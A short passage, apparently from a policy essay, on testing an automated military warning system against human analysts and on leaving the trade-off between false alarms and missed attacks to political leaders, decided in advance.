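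Reviewers also need to compare the system with people. Deeks suggests that states should hesitate to deploy a system unless it is more accurate than people, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Reviewers could give the same staged events to analysts working without the software. If the analysts did better, the government would have a clear reason not to install it.

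Passing these tests would show that the system met certain requirements, but not that any war it helped to start was necessary. Reviewers also cannot decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one attack. Political leaders have to decide that, and they should do so in writing before a crisis, when they can still consider both kinds of mistake calmly.
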